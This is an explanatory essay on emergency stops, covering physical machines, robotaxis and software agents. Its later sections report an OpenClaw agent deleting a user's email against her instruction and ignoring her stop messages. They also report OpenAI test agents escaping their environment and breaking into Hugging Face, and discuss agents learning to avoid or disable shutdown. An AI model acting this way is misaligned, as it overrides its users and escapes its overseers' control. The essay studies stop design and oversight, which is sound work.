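Everyone in a mine's danger zone can carry a stop because the mine's operator controls who enters. Western Australia's code of practice, the Department of Mines and Petroleum's *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), recommends controlling access to autonomous areas and making sure people know the emergency plan before they enter the site. Even the mine's own emergency team should get a briefing from someone who works with the autonomous machines, and may need an escort. A city can't do any of this for pedestrians, so a public stop on a street has to be on the machine.

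### A robot that people can stop with a knife

The Californian start-up Satyress is developing a rescue and forestry robot, ThreeHalves, which is supposed to have a stop that works from a distance without radio. The robot has four legs and a horned humanoid torso, and weighs about 240 pounds (109 kilograms). A person will control it remotely, so it is not autonomous.

The robot has air reservoirs in its chest and on its back. If they lose pressure, pins lock all of its joints, according to The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top*. Pictures on the company's website suggest puncturing the reservoirs with a knife or a gun. The parking brake on a heavy lorry works similarly, because springs apply it and air pressure holds it off.

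The instructions had been online for over a year when they became famous in July 2026. Satyress told The Debrief that nobody can guarantee that software will never have a control problem, and that a puncture would lock the robot without necessarily ruining it.

This is a better target than the fuel cut-off button that police shot at on the runaway CSX locomotive, because a hole keeps leaking after the bullet has gone. But there is no working ThreeHalves to test it on. The founder, who has one colleague, described the robot to FOX Weather's *Meet Threehalves* as half-built. Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs* describes the stop as instant, which is best read as a design goal. Air takes time to escape through a small hole, and locking an arm wouldn't necessarily switch off the chainsaw attached to it.

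Shooting a robot is also dangerous for anyone behind it. A Newsweek article, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *Terrifying Rescue Robot Comes With Instructions To ‘Kill It’* (2026), points out that the company's guidance doesn't make firing a weapon legal.

ThreeHalves will also have an ordinary emergency stop button, but it will be on the robot's stomach, within reach of both its arms. The horns may be the more practical safeguard, since nobody has to operate them. They slow the robot down in a standard doorway, and Satyress can fit larger ones that keep it from getting through.

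Publishing the instructions helps only the people who have read them. Marking the reservoirs on the robot would help everyone else, but it would also help vandals. A vandal who punctures a reservoir would probably do less damage than a runaway robot with a chainsaw.

### Stops that work when someone lets go

An injured or unconscious person can't press a button, so a hold-to-run control lets the machine move only while someone holds the control. Examples include the bar on a lawnmower handle and the handle that the driver of Boston's runaway Red Line train had wedged in place. People wedge or tape these controls because holding one all day is tiring.

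A collapsing operator can also keep a machine moving. Australian Mining Review, in an article promoting a wireless stop, describes an excavator operator in the United States who had a heart attack in 2012 and slumped onto the control that swings the machine round. The excavator, which was not autonomous, kept turning, and nobody could safely reach its emergency stop. Because of this risk, the three-position grip used in robot programming also stops the machine when the worker clenches it.

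On small boats, the usual loss-of-signal stop is a lanyard that connects the operator to an engine cut-off switch. If the operator falls overboard, the lanyard pulls out of the switch and the engine stops, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *New Law Requiring Use of Engine Cut-Off Switches*. Some versions use a wireless device instead. Stopping the engine keeps the boat from leaving its operator behind and the propeller from hitting anyone in the water. A three-bladed propeller turning at 3,200 revolutions per minute can strike a person 160 times a second, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Engine Cut-Off Switch*.

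Most American boats had the switch for decades before any law required it. A 2018 federal law made it compulsory on new boats under 26 feet (7.9 metres) with engines of at least 3 horsepower. But the main problem, according to Trade Only Today, was that people weren't using the switches they already had. Since 1 April 2021, the operator of such a boat has had to use the link whenever the boat is planing or above displacement speed, roughly fast enough to ride up on the water. Fines start at $100, according to Hawaii DLNR's *New Federal Lanyard Law for Boats Under 26′*.

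An operator can easily defeat a lanyard by leaving it unclipped or clipping it to the seat. Accidental stops probably encourage this, since stepping away from the wheel to fetch a rope can cut the engine.

### Stops that depend on a radio signal

A machine with nobody aboard can use a watchdog timer, which triggers a stop if no message arrives within a set time. AutonomouStuff's *SafeStop Wireless Emergency Stop System* (2019) describes one for driverless vehicles with a transmitter that works from up to 6 miles (10 km) away. If the transmitter's battery dies, the vehicle stops. This is much safer than the A-Stop, where a dead transmitter does not trigger a stop.

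The drawback is that a brief radio dropout also stops the vehicle. Whoever sets the timer can allow longer gaps, at a price. Suppose a site's radio link fails for more than half a second 20 times a day, but for more than two seconds only once. Raising the limit from half a second to two seconds avoids 19 false stops a day. It also lets a truck moving at 40 km/h travel another 17 metres before it brakes. (These figures are invented.)

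A machine can also behave badly while its signal is good. A loss-of-signal stop would have helped on I-280 only if the Waymo taxi had happened to lose its connection just as it tried to pass the police.

Restarting can be more dangerous than failing to stop. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss that began when a communications trailer failed at a mine. Two autonomous haul trucks stopped, and the mine sent two operators to recover them manually. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't restart.

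In fact, both trucks still had a connection. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs, and the system was projecting a "safety bubble" around those vehicles. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared and the trucks resumed carrying out their previous command while the operators were moving to board. Each truck sounded its horn twice. One operator got into a cab and took control, and the other got out of the way.

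The trucks had lights showing their mode, but the operators didn't look at them. WorkSafe Western Australia also lists confusion about the modes among the contributing causes, and notes that the trucks didn't detect people about to board. If the operators had set a stop that only they could clear, these problems would have mattered much less.

Smaller robots can have the same fault. *Releasing the emergency stop*, a manual from Robot House, a university laboratory, warns that the robot may keep its old destination and head for it as soon as someone releases the stop.

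### Reasons to leave the stop to trained people

A stop button on the outside of a robotaxi would make it easy for a robber to stop the car and get to its passenger. Passengers already have reason to worry, because *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports that vandals left one rider helpless and in grave danger.

Attackers don't need a button to stop a driverless car, because it brakes for people standing in front of it. *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024) describes how a crowd in the city's Chinatown surrounded an empty Waymo in February 2024, broke its windows and set it on fire with fireworks. A latching button would also keep the car from leaving once the attackers stepped aside. This is a serious disadvantage and a good reason to let passengers or remote staff release the stop.

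A prankster who stops a car on a railway crossing could kill the people inside, whereas a trained operator would at least know to get the car across first.

Well-meaning people make mistakes too. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to find firefighters opening the door to ask if he was all right. A worried passer-by who saw a motionless passenger might well press a stop button, which would usually be harmless and would occasionally save someone.

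In July 2026, US officials warned that foreign adversaries could interfere remotely with networked robots, according to a ChinaTechNews repost. Someone who broke into a fleet's stop system might halt every vehicle at once. This is an argument against remote stops, including those that trained staff use, but not against physical buttons, which nobody can press from another country.

Mining provides the best evidence for relying on trained people. At BHP's Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the rate of haul-truck incidents fell by more than 90 per cent over the four years in which autonomous trucks arrived, according to *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024). That figure doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the trucks, and the two operators in the near miss were mine staff doing their job.

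### The 2023 cone protests

The most useful evidence on misuse comes from Safe Street Rebel, a protest group that found it could stop a driverless taxi by putting a traffic cone on the bonnet. The car turned on its flashing orange lights and stayed put until someone removed the cone, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*. Group members did this dozens of times over a few months in San Francisco to protest against the spread of the cars, not to stop malfunctioning ones.

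Mission Local (2023) sent a reporter out with the group on a Saturday night in July, shortly before a state commission was to vote on expanding the taxi services. The group stopped three cars between about 10 and 11 p.m. On its busiest night that week, it had stopped about 10 cars, some more than once. Company staff could arrive to free a car within 10 minutes.

The protesters tried to avoid bus stops and the middle of intersections, and their video, as quoted by Fortune (2023), told people to make sure the car was empty. Even so, they once tried to put a cone on a Waymo whose dark windows hid a passenger, who swore at them. Less careful protesters will make this mistake more often.

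Waymo called the practice vandalism, and Cruise warned that it could cause congestion. The city's transport agency didn't endorse it either, because it was already worried about stalled cars getting in the way of buses and emergency crews.

KQED reported about 100 Waymos on the road at any one time and 300 Cruise cars at night. If all 400 drove for eight hours a night, they totaled 3,200 hours, so the protesters' 10 stops on the worst night amount to roughly one per 320 hours of driving. If "dozens" means 50 stops in three months, the average was about one per 5,800 hours, counting only night driving.

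A permanent button might attract more misuse than the week of protests did, because nobody would have to find a cone first, or it might attract less once the novelty wore off. Escalators and trains have had public stop controls for decades, and their operators presumably know how often people press them for fun. Those figures would be a better guide than the protests, but few seem to have been published.

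### When halting is the dangerous part

A stopped machine can be a hazard, as when a car is stuck on a level crossing, in a fast lane or in front of an ambulance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists mass strandings of robotaxis alongside collisions among its examples of safety problems.

The act of stopping can also cause an accident. Cutting the power can make a two-legged robot fall, as Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety* warns, and wheeled robots can tip over. Avular cautions that a sharp emergency stop could topple its robot if it is carrying something tall and heavy. A robot on wheels starts to tip forwards when its deceleration exceeds

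a = g × b/h

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels, and h is the height of the centre of mass. If b is 0.3 metres and h is 0.5 metres, the limit is 5.9 metres per second squared. A tall load that raises h to 0.9 metres lowers the limit to 3.3. Braking at 4 metres per second squared would therefore be fine for the empty robot and tip over the loaded one.

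Slopes are another problem. On the robot in ROBOTIS's *Emergency Stop Button*, the motors keep applying torque after a stop so that it can't slide downhill. By contrast, the manual *Emergency Stop* describes a robot that people can push around easily once somebody presses the button on its back, which is useful in a corridor but risky on a ramp.

### Stopping a machine and then moving it

A false stop does much less harm if people can push the stopped machine. On a level road, a 2,200-kilogram car in neutral takes roughly 260 newtons to keep rolling, which one or two adults can manage. They could get it off a railway crossing without help from its software. On a 5 per cent slope, gravity pulls the car downhill with a force of nearly 1,100 newtons, and it could easily run somebody over. A lever that frees the brakes only while a person holds it would help, because the car would stop again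 as soon as they let go.

People also need to know who may restart the machine. The A-Stop handles this well. Anyone in the area can stop a truck, but only the people who stopped it can clear the stop, and only the control room can send the truck somewhere. A street version could let any bystander stop a delivery robot and push it aside, while a remote operator checks the cameras before letting it drive again. A prankster could then hold up the robot for a few minutes but couldn't make it drive.

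### Weighing runaways against false stops

A public stop is worth having if

r × H > m × C

where r is the number of runaways per hour of operation, H is the harm that the stop avoids in an average runaway, m is the number of false stops per hour, and C is the average cost of a false stop.

In an example with invented numbers, a machine runs away once every 100,000 hours and a stop button prevents $50,000 of harm each time, so the button saves an average of $0.50 an hour. If a false stop costs $100 and happens every 500 hours, false stops cost $0.20 an hour, and the button is worth having. If people misuse the button every 100 hours, false stops cost $1.00 an hour, which is more than the button saves. The break-even point is one false stop every 200 hours.

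H should include only the harm that a public button would prevent. If the average runaway does $200,000 of damage but a bystander could reach the button in time in one case out of four, H is $50,000. Almost nobody could reach the button on a taxi at freeway speed, so H is close to zero and even rare misuse would do more harm than the button prevents.

Rare disasters can account for most of C, the average cost of a false stop. Suppose one false stop in 10,000 leaves a car on a railway crossing and leads to a $5 million accident. That adds $500 to C. If bystanders can push the machine aside, a false stop might cost only $20. The table compares these cases with a benefit of $0.50 an hour. All the dollar figures are invented, and only the rate in the last row comes from real events.

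| Case | Hours between false stops | Cost of each | Cost per hour | Does the button pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional misuse | 500 | $100 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Frequent misuse | 100 | $100 | $1.00 | No |
| Occasional misuse with a small risk of disaster | 500 | $600 | $1.20 | No |
| Frequent misuse of a machine that is easy to push aside | 100 | $20 | $0.20 | Yes |
| Misuse at the rate of the busiest cone protest | 320 | $100 | $0.31 | Yes |

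Where the machine is and how easily people can move it therefore matter as much as how often people misuse the button. The numbers support putting a public stop button on a pavement robot, but they are strong evidence against putting one on a car that uses level crossings, unless the button is disabled while the car is on a crossing.

The company and the public may also disagree about whether a button is worth having. The company pays for nearly all the false stops, while a bystander may suffer most of the harm from a runaway machine. A company that counts only its own costs could reject a button that would be worthwhile overall, so the choice shouldn't be left entirely to companies.

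A trial could measure the misuse rate fairly cheaply. Fifty delivery robots with public stop buttons, each working 10 hours a day, would together run for 100,000 hours in 200 days. At one false stop every 500 hours, they would record about 200, enough for a good estimate. But at the invented runaway rate they would have only about one runaway, so estimating the buttons' benefit would require data from much larger fleets.

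## Whether people can reach the stop for a software agent

In February 2026, an AI agent began deleting Summer Yue's email, and she couldn't stop it from her phone. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on her Mac mini and took instructions by chat message. In posts that Willison (2026) quoted on his software blog, she wrote that she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

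Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and had told it not to act until she said so. The routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the older parts of a long conversation, and her instruction to wait was lost.

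A screenshot shows Meta's AI alignment director asking the OpenClaw agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail. She finally killed its processes on the Mac mini, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*.

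Yue noticed the danger, the first of the six steps in stopping a machine, while the agent was still working. She seems not to have found the control, which is the second step. Commenters told her afterwards that OpenClaw had a hard-coded stop command, the single word "stop", but it probably worked only when sent on its own. Her messages included other words, so the agent would have treated them as conversation. The messages seem to have arrived, so the phone link wasn't the problem. The other control was the computer itself, which she had to run to reach. Killing the processes halted the agent, and neither Yue's posts nor the press accounts mention it starting again.

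OpenClaw (2026) added stop phrases, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", in version 2026.2.24, which, judging by its number, was released the day after Willison's post. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, contains all three of Yue's orders, but a message must still match a listed phrase to stop the agent. If somebody types "stop deleting my emails", the agent would apparently treat the message as more guidance and, by default, take it into account the next time it calls the model.

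That sort of guidance is a poor substitute for a stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes tests in which users added to, revised or withdrew a request while an agent was working on a website. Across six language models, even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions.

Software developers also differ from ISO on who should be able to use a stop. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-8m9v-xpgf-g99m* (2026) lists unauthorised senders' ability to trigger OpenClaw's stop phrases as a flaw. ISO's rule that anyone who might need an emergency stop should be able to reach it suits a button on a machine, but a stranger could halt a badly protected agent repeatedly from anywhere.

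### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A much more expensive case involved ordinary trading software, not an AI agent. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market over about 45 minutes. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

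Knight had installed new code on its order router, a system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. That server still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the setting that switched that function on. The function was originally designed to stop sending orders when it had bought or sold enough shares, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that tracked those shares, so the server kept trading without limit.

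Knight's router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, an average of almost 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the router ran.

Staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account. Their monitoring tool raised no alarm, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

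The servers belonged to Knight, so the stop was within physical reach, but Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. To try to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, and those servers then began running the old function too.

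The engineers were trying to repair the router when they needed to disconnect it. They may have hesitated because the router normally handled about 1 per cent of all trading in listed US shares, and disconnecting it would have hurt customers. ISO's rule that people should be able to press an emergency stop without considering the effects is meant to prevent this kind of delay.

An automatic limit would have been much faster than any person. The account where the holdings accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second. Disconnecting the router after one minute would still have let through nearly 90,000 trades. Knight evidently knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it had them for some of another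 group's trading strategies.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the regulator's first case under its rule on market access, according to the SEC (2013).

### How many agents have a documented stop

Most agents in wide use have a documented stop, but a substantial minority don't seem to. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025 and found a way to pause or stop 20 of them. Four others (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) had no documented stop even though they could act autonomously.

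Some business platforms could only stop all of a company's agents at once or withdraw them from service. An employee can reach a stop like that, but may well hesitate to use it when only one agent is malfunctioning, because it would also shut down the agents that are working properly.

The index is based on documentation rather than tests, so an agent without a documented stop may still have one, though an undocumented stop is of little use to a user in a hurry. A worse problem is that a documented stop may not work. OpenClaw, for example, had a stop command that didn't help Yue.

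Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls in six open-source frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. In every framework, at least one control fell short of what its name implied. Actions could still take effect after someone cancelled a task or its time limit passed, and some went ahead while the agent was supposedly waiting for a person's approval. Khan found the approval problem less of a concern in realistic customer-service tasks, where the models tended to make changes one at a time. The tests show that these failures can happen but are weaker evidence of how often they do.

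In *The Law of Stop*, a larger survey of AI incidents of all kinds, Perez (2026) had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of harm and found no stop in roughly 80 per cent. Where a stop had been possible, the cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means, while those involving informational, economic and societal harms mostly lacked the authority. An agent that somebody halts before it does damage is unlikely to appear in a collection of harmful incidents, so the 80 per cent is not the failure rate of stop controls.

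### What keeps running after a stop

A person who halts a robot arm can see that it has stopped. Halting a software agent is harder to confirm, because the agent may have started other programs, handed work to other agents or scheduled tasks for later, and the stop control may stop only some of these.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets out rules for the software that surrounds a language model and runs its commands. Once that software accepts a stop, it should start no new command and make no new request to the model. It should also withdraw any pending request for a person's approval, so that a late click on "approve" can't set off an action. Helper agents should stop too. Commands already running are harder to handle, because killing them loses partial work and may leave a file half written. Background work may continue under these rules as long as the software reports it to the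 model.

It also recommends testing a stop at every stage of a task and repeating some of the tests thirty times. Repetition is sensible because a stop button that passes one test may fail the next, depending on which of two events happens a few milliseconds earlier.

According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, typing "/stop" in a chat cancels the agent's current work and all the sub-agents below it. If some cancellations fail, OpenClaw reports how many. But commands that the agent deliberately started in the background keep running, and the user has to kill those separately.

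By default, an agent can have five active helpers, each of which can have five of its own, and so on for five levels. In principle, one agent could have 3,905 helpers under it (5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Hardly anyone would run that many, but even a dozen would be too many for a person to find and stop one by one.

Shutting down the program can be less effective than using the stop command. OpenClaw can now resume unfinished helpers after a restart, but it does not resume those that a user has explicitly stopped. Someone who kills the processes, as Yue did, may therefore find some of the work continuing when the program next starts.

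Scheduled tasks can have the same problem. Willison (2026) notes that Cowork, an agent from the AI company Anthropic, skips a scheduled task if its desktop app is closed, then runs it automatically when the user reopens the app. This is convenient for a weekly report, but it means that a user who closes the app to prevent a task only postpones it.

Some actions can't be undone. The commands in Yue's screenshot moved messages to the trash, where people can usually restore them for a while. A payment or an email to a stranger is harder to recall. When Knight's router stopped, the company still held billions of dollars' worth of positions it had never meant to take.

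For this reason, some definitions of interruptibility go beyond halting an agent and keeping it halted. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes the ability to reverse an agent's actions, and makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for reversing them when necessary. Being able to reverse every action at any point is too much to expect of an agent that sends email. A more realistic rule would delay irreversible actions for a minute or require approval for them.

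Under the same guidance, developers should build shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. Yue's instruction to wait was part of the text inside that loop, so the software could drop it when condensing that text.

### Two theories of the off switch

Years before agents like OpenClaw existed, researchers studied the related problem of how to build a machine that has no incentive to avoid its off switch.

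In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot whose software learns from rewards. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for going out to about 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners would prefer it to fetch the boxes. A different robot might learn to disable its stop button to avoid losing rewards.

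Their solution is to make the interruption part of the agent's own behaviour, so that it doesn't count as part of the task. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. When people can interrupt the agent, its policy becomes

π′ = θI × π_stop + (1 − θI) × π

where π is the agent's ordinary policy and π_stop is the behaviour the operator imposes, such as standing still. In the simplest case, I is 1 when someone has pressed the button and 0 otherwise. The remaining term, θ, is the probability that the button works, and it rises towards 1 as the agent learns.

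An agent is safely interruptible if interruptions don't keep it from learning to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a common learning method, is safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. Another method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually takes next, so a forced shutdown lowers its estimate of the actions that came before. A small change to Sarsa makes it safely interruptible too.

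The proofs require θ, the probability that the button works, to stay below 1 while the agent is learning, so the button sometimes fails. For the most general agent in the paper, θ is 1 − 1/log(t + 1) after t steps. After a million steps, the button would still have about a 7 per cent chance of failing at any one step. The operator can try again at the next step, which may be soon enough for a slow robot, but ISO would not accept an emergency stop that worked this way.

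*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering an action whose value to a person is U, which the robot doesn't know exactly. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational person allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. The paper proves that if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The advantage usually grows with the robot's uncertainty. A robot that is certain what the person wants gains nothing by waiting, and does worse by waiting if the person might make a mistake.

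The result depends on the person choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch.

Both theories also assume that the person can use the switch. Orseau and Armstrong's model begins once someone has pressed the button. In the off-switch game, the robot waits for as long as the person needs. Neither includes a person typing the wrong phrase on a phone while the agent carries on, so Yue's agent could not have used either one to judge how much to rely on her being able to stop it.

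### A worked example of relying on a stop

The following example is original and its numbers are invented. An agent is considering an action that is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting with no possibility of a stop is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If the agent asks first, as in the off-switch game, a rational person approves the action only if it is good, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person approved at random, asking would be worth −1, which is worse than doing nothing.

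Now suppose that the agent starts without asking and relies on someone to stop it if the action turns out badly. Let r be the probability that the person stops it in time, which here means before any harm is done. Starting is then worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 × (1 − r) = 8r − 2.

Starting beats doing nothing only when r is greater than 0.25.

| Chance of a stop in time (r) | Value of starting | Value of asking first |
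|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5.2 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Asking is at least as good as starting in every row, but the values in the table are for a person who always answers. If the person answers only half the time and the agent otherwise does nothing, asking is worth 3, and starting is better when r exceeds 0.625. An agent that asks too many questions could easily lead its users to answer that rarely.

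The greater the possible harm, the more reliable the stop needs to be. If the bad outcome is −200 instead of −20, starting is worthwhile only when r is above 0.925. A one-in-four chance of a stop might be good enough for tidying a folder, but an agent that can empty a bank account would need a very reliable stop.

Designers can easily overestimate r. A designer who believes that r is 0.9 expects to gain 5.2 from each action, but if r is actually 0.1, each action loses 1.2 on average. The designer can measure part of r by asking users, without warning, to try to stop the agent from a phone without the manual.

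Part of r depends on whether anyone acts at all, even when the stop is simple and easy to reach. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at Davis station near Boston, where a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

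### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that require a way to stop software. Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. A personal assistant that sorts email, like Yue's, would probably not count as high-risk.

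These requirements don't apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as lifts.

Perez criticises the article for leaving out who may stop the system, when they may do so and what counts as a safe state. A safe state is fairly easy to describe for a lift, but harder for an agent halfway through moving a company's customer records from one database to another. Halting at once could leave both databases incomplete, and the article doesn't specify whether the agent should finish, undo the transfer or stop where it is.

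The article gives control of the stop to people assigned to oversee the system, much as the Machinery Regulation gives it to a supervisor. A job applicant who discovers a recruitment agent sending false information to employers would have to find someone at the company and persuade them to stop it. Other countries mostly require less. Of the 40 AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, seven contain binding requirements for a stop.

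### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Speed is the most obvious difference between software agents and physical robots. A pavement robot travels about 13 metres in the 8.5 seconds a bystander takes to find and press its stop button. Knight's router made about 12,600 trades in the same time. For software that acts this fast, moving the stop button closer to the user achieves little, and automatic limits on the number or value of actions matter much more. An agent that pauses to call a language model between commands is slower, so a person still has a chance to stop it, as Yue did.

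An agent also has no body to block or hold down. The nearest equivalents are cutting its network connection, changing the passwords it uses or switching off the computer. Yue could switch off the computer because the program was running on her own machine. If it had been running in a distant data centre, she could not have reached the computer. She might have been able to withdraw the program's access to her email account from her phone, but only if she found the right settings page quickly. Access that expires unless someone renews it would act as a loss-of-signal stop, so nobody would have to find that page.

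People affected by a software agent can sometimes block it from their systems without being able to stop it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could protect its own systems but had no control over the agents.

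Software can also run as many copies at once. Stopping one leaves the others running, and a person may not know how many there are. The company that supplies the model can sometimes stop them all, but this can also cut off users who weren't meant to be affected. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it didn't fully restore access until 1 July, according to Perez. A model that anyone can download has no central stop.

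*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that a sufficiently capable AI agent may resist or get around shutdown to preserve its goals, though nothing suggests that the Waymo taxi on I-280 was avoiding a shutdown.
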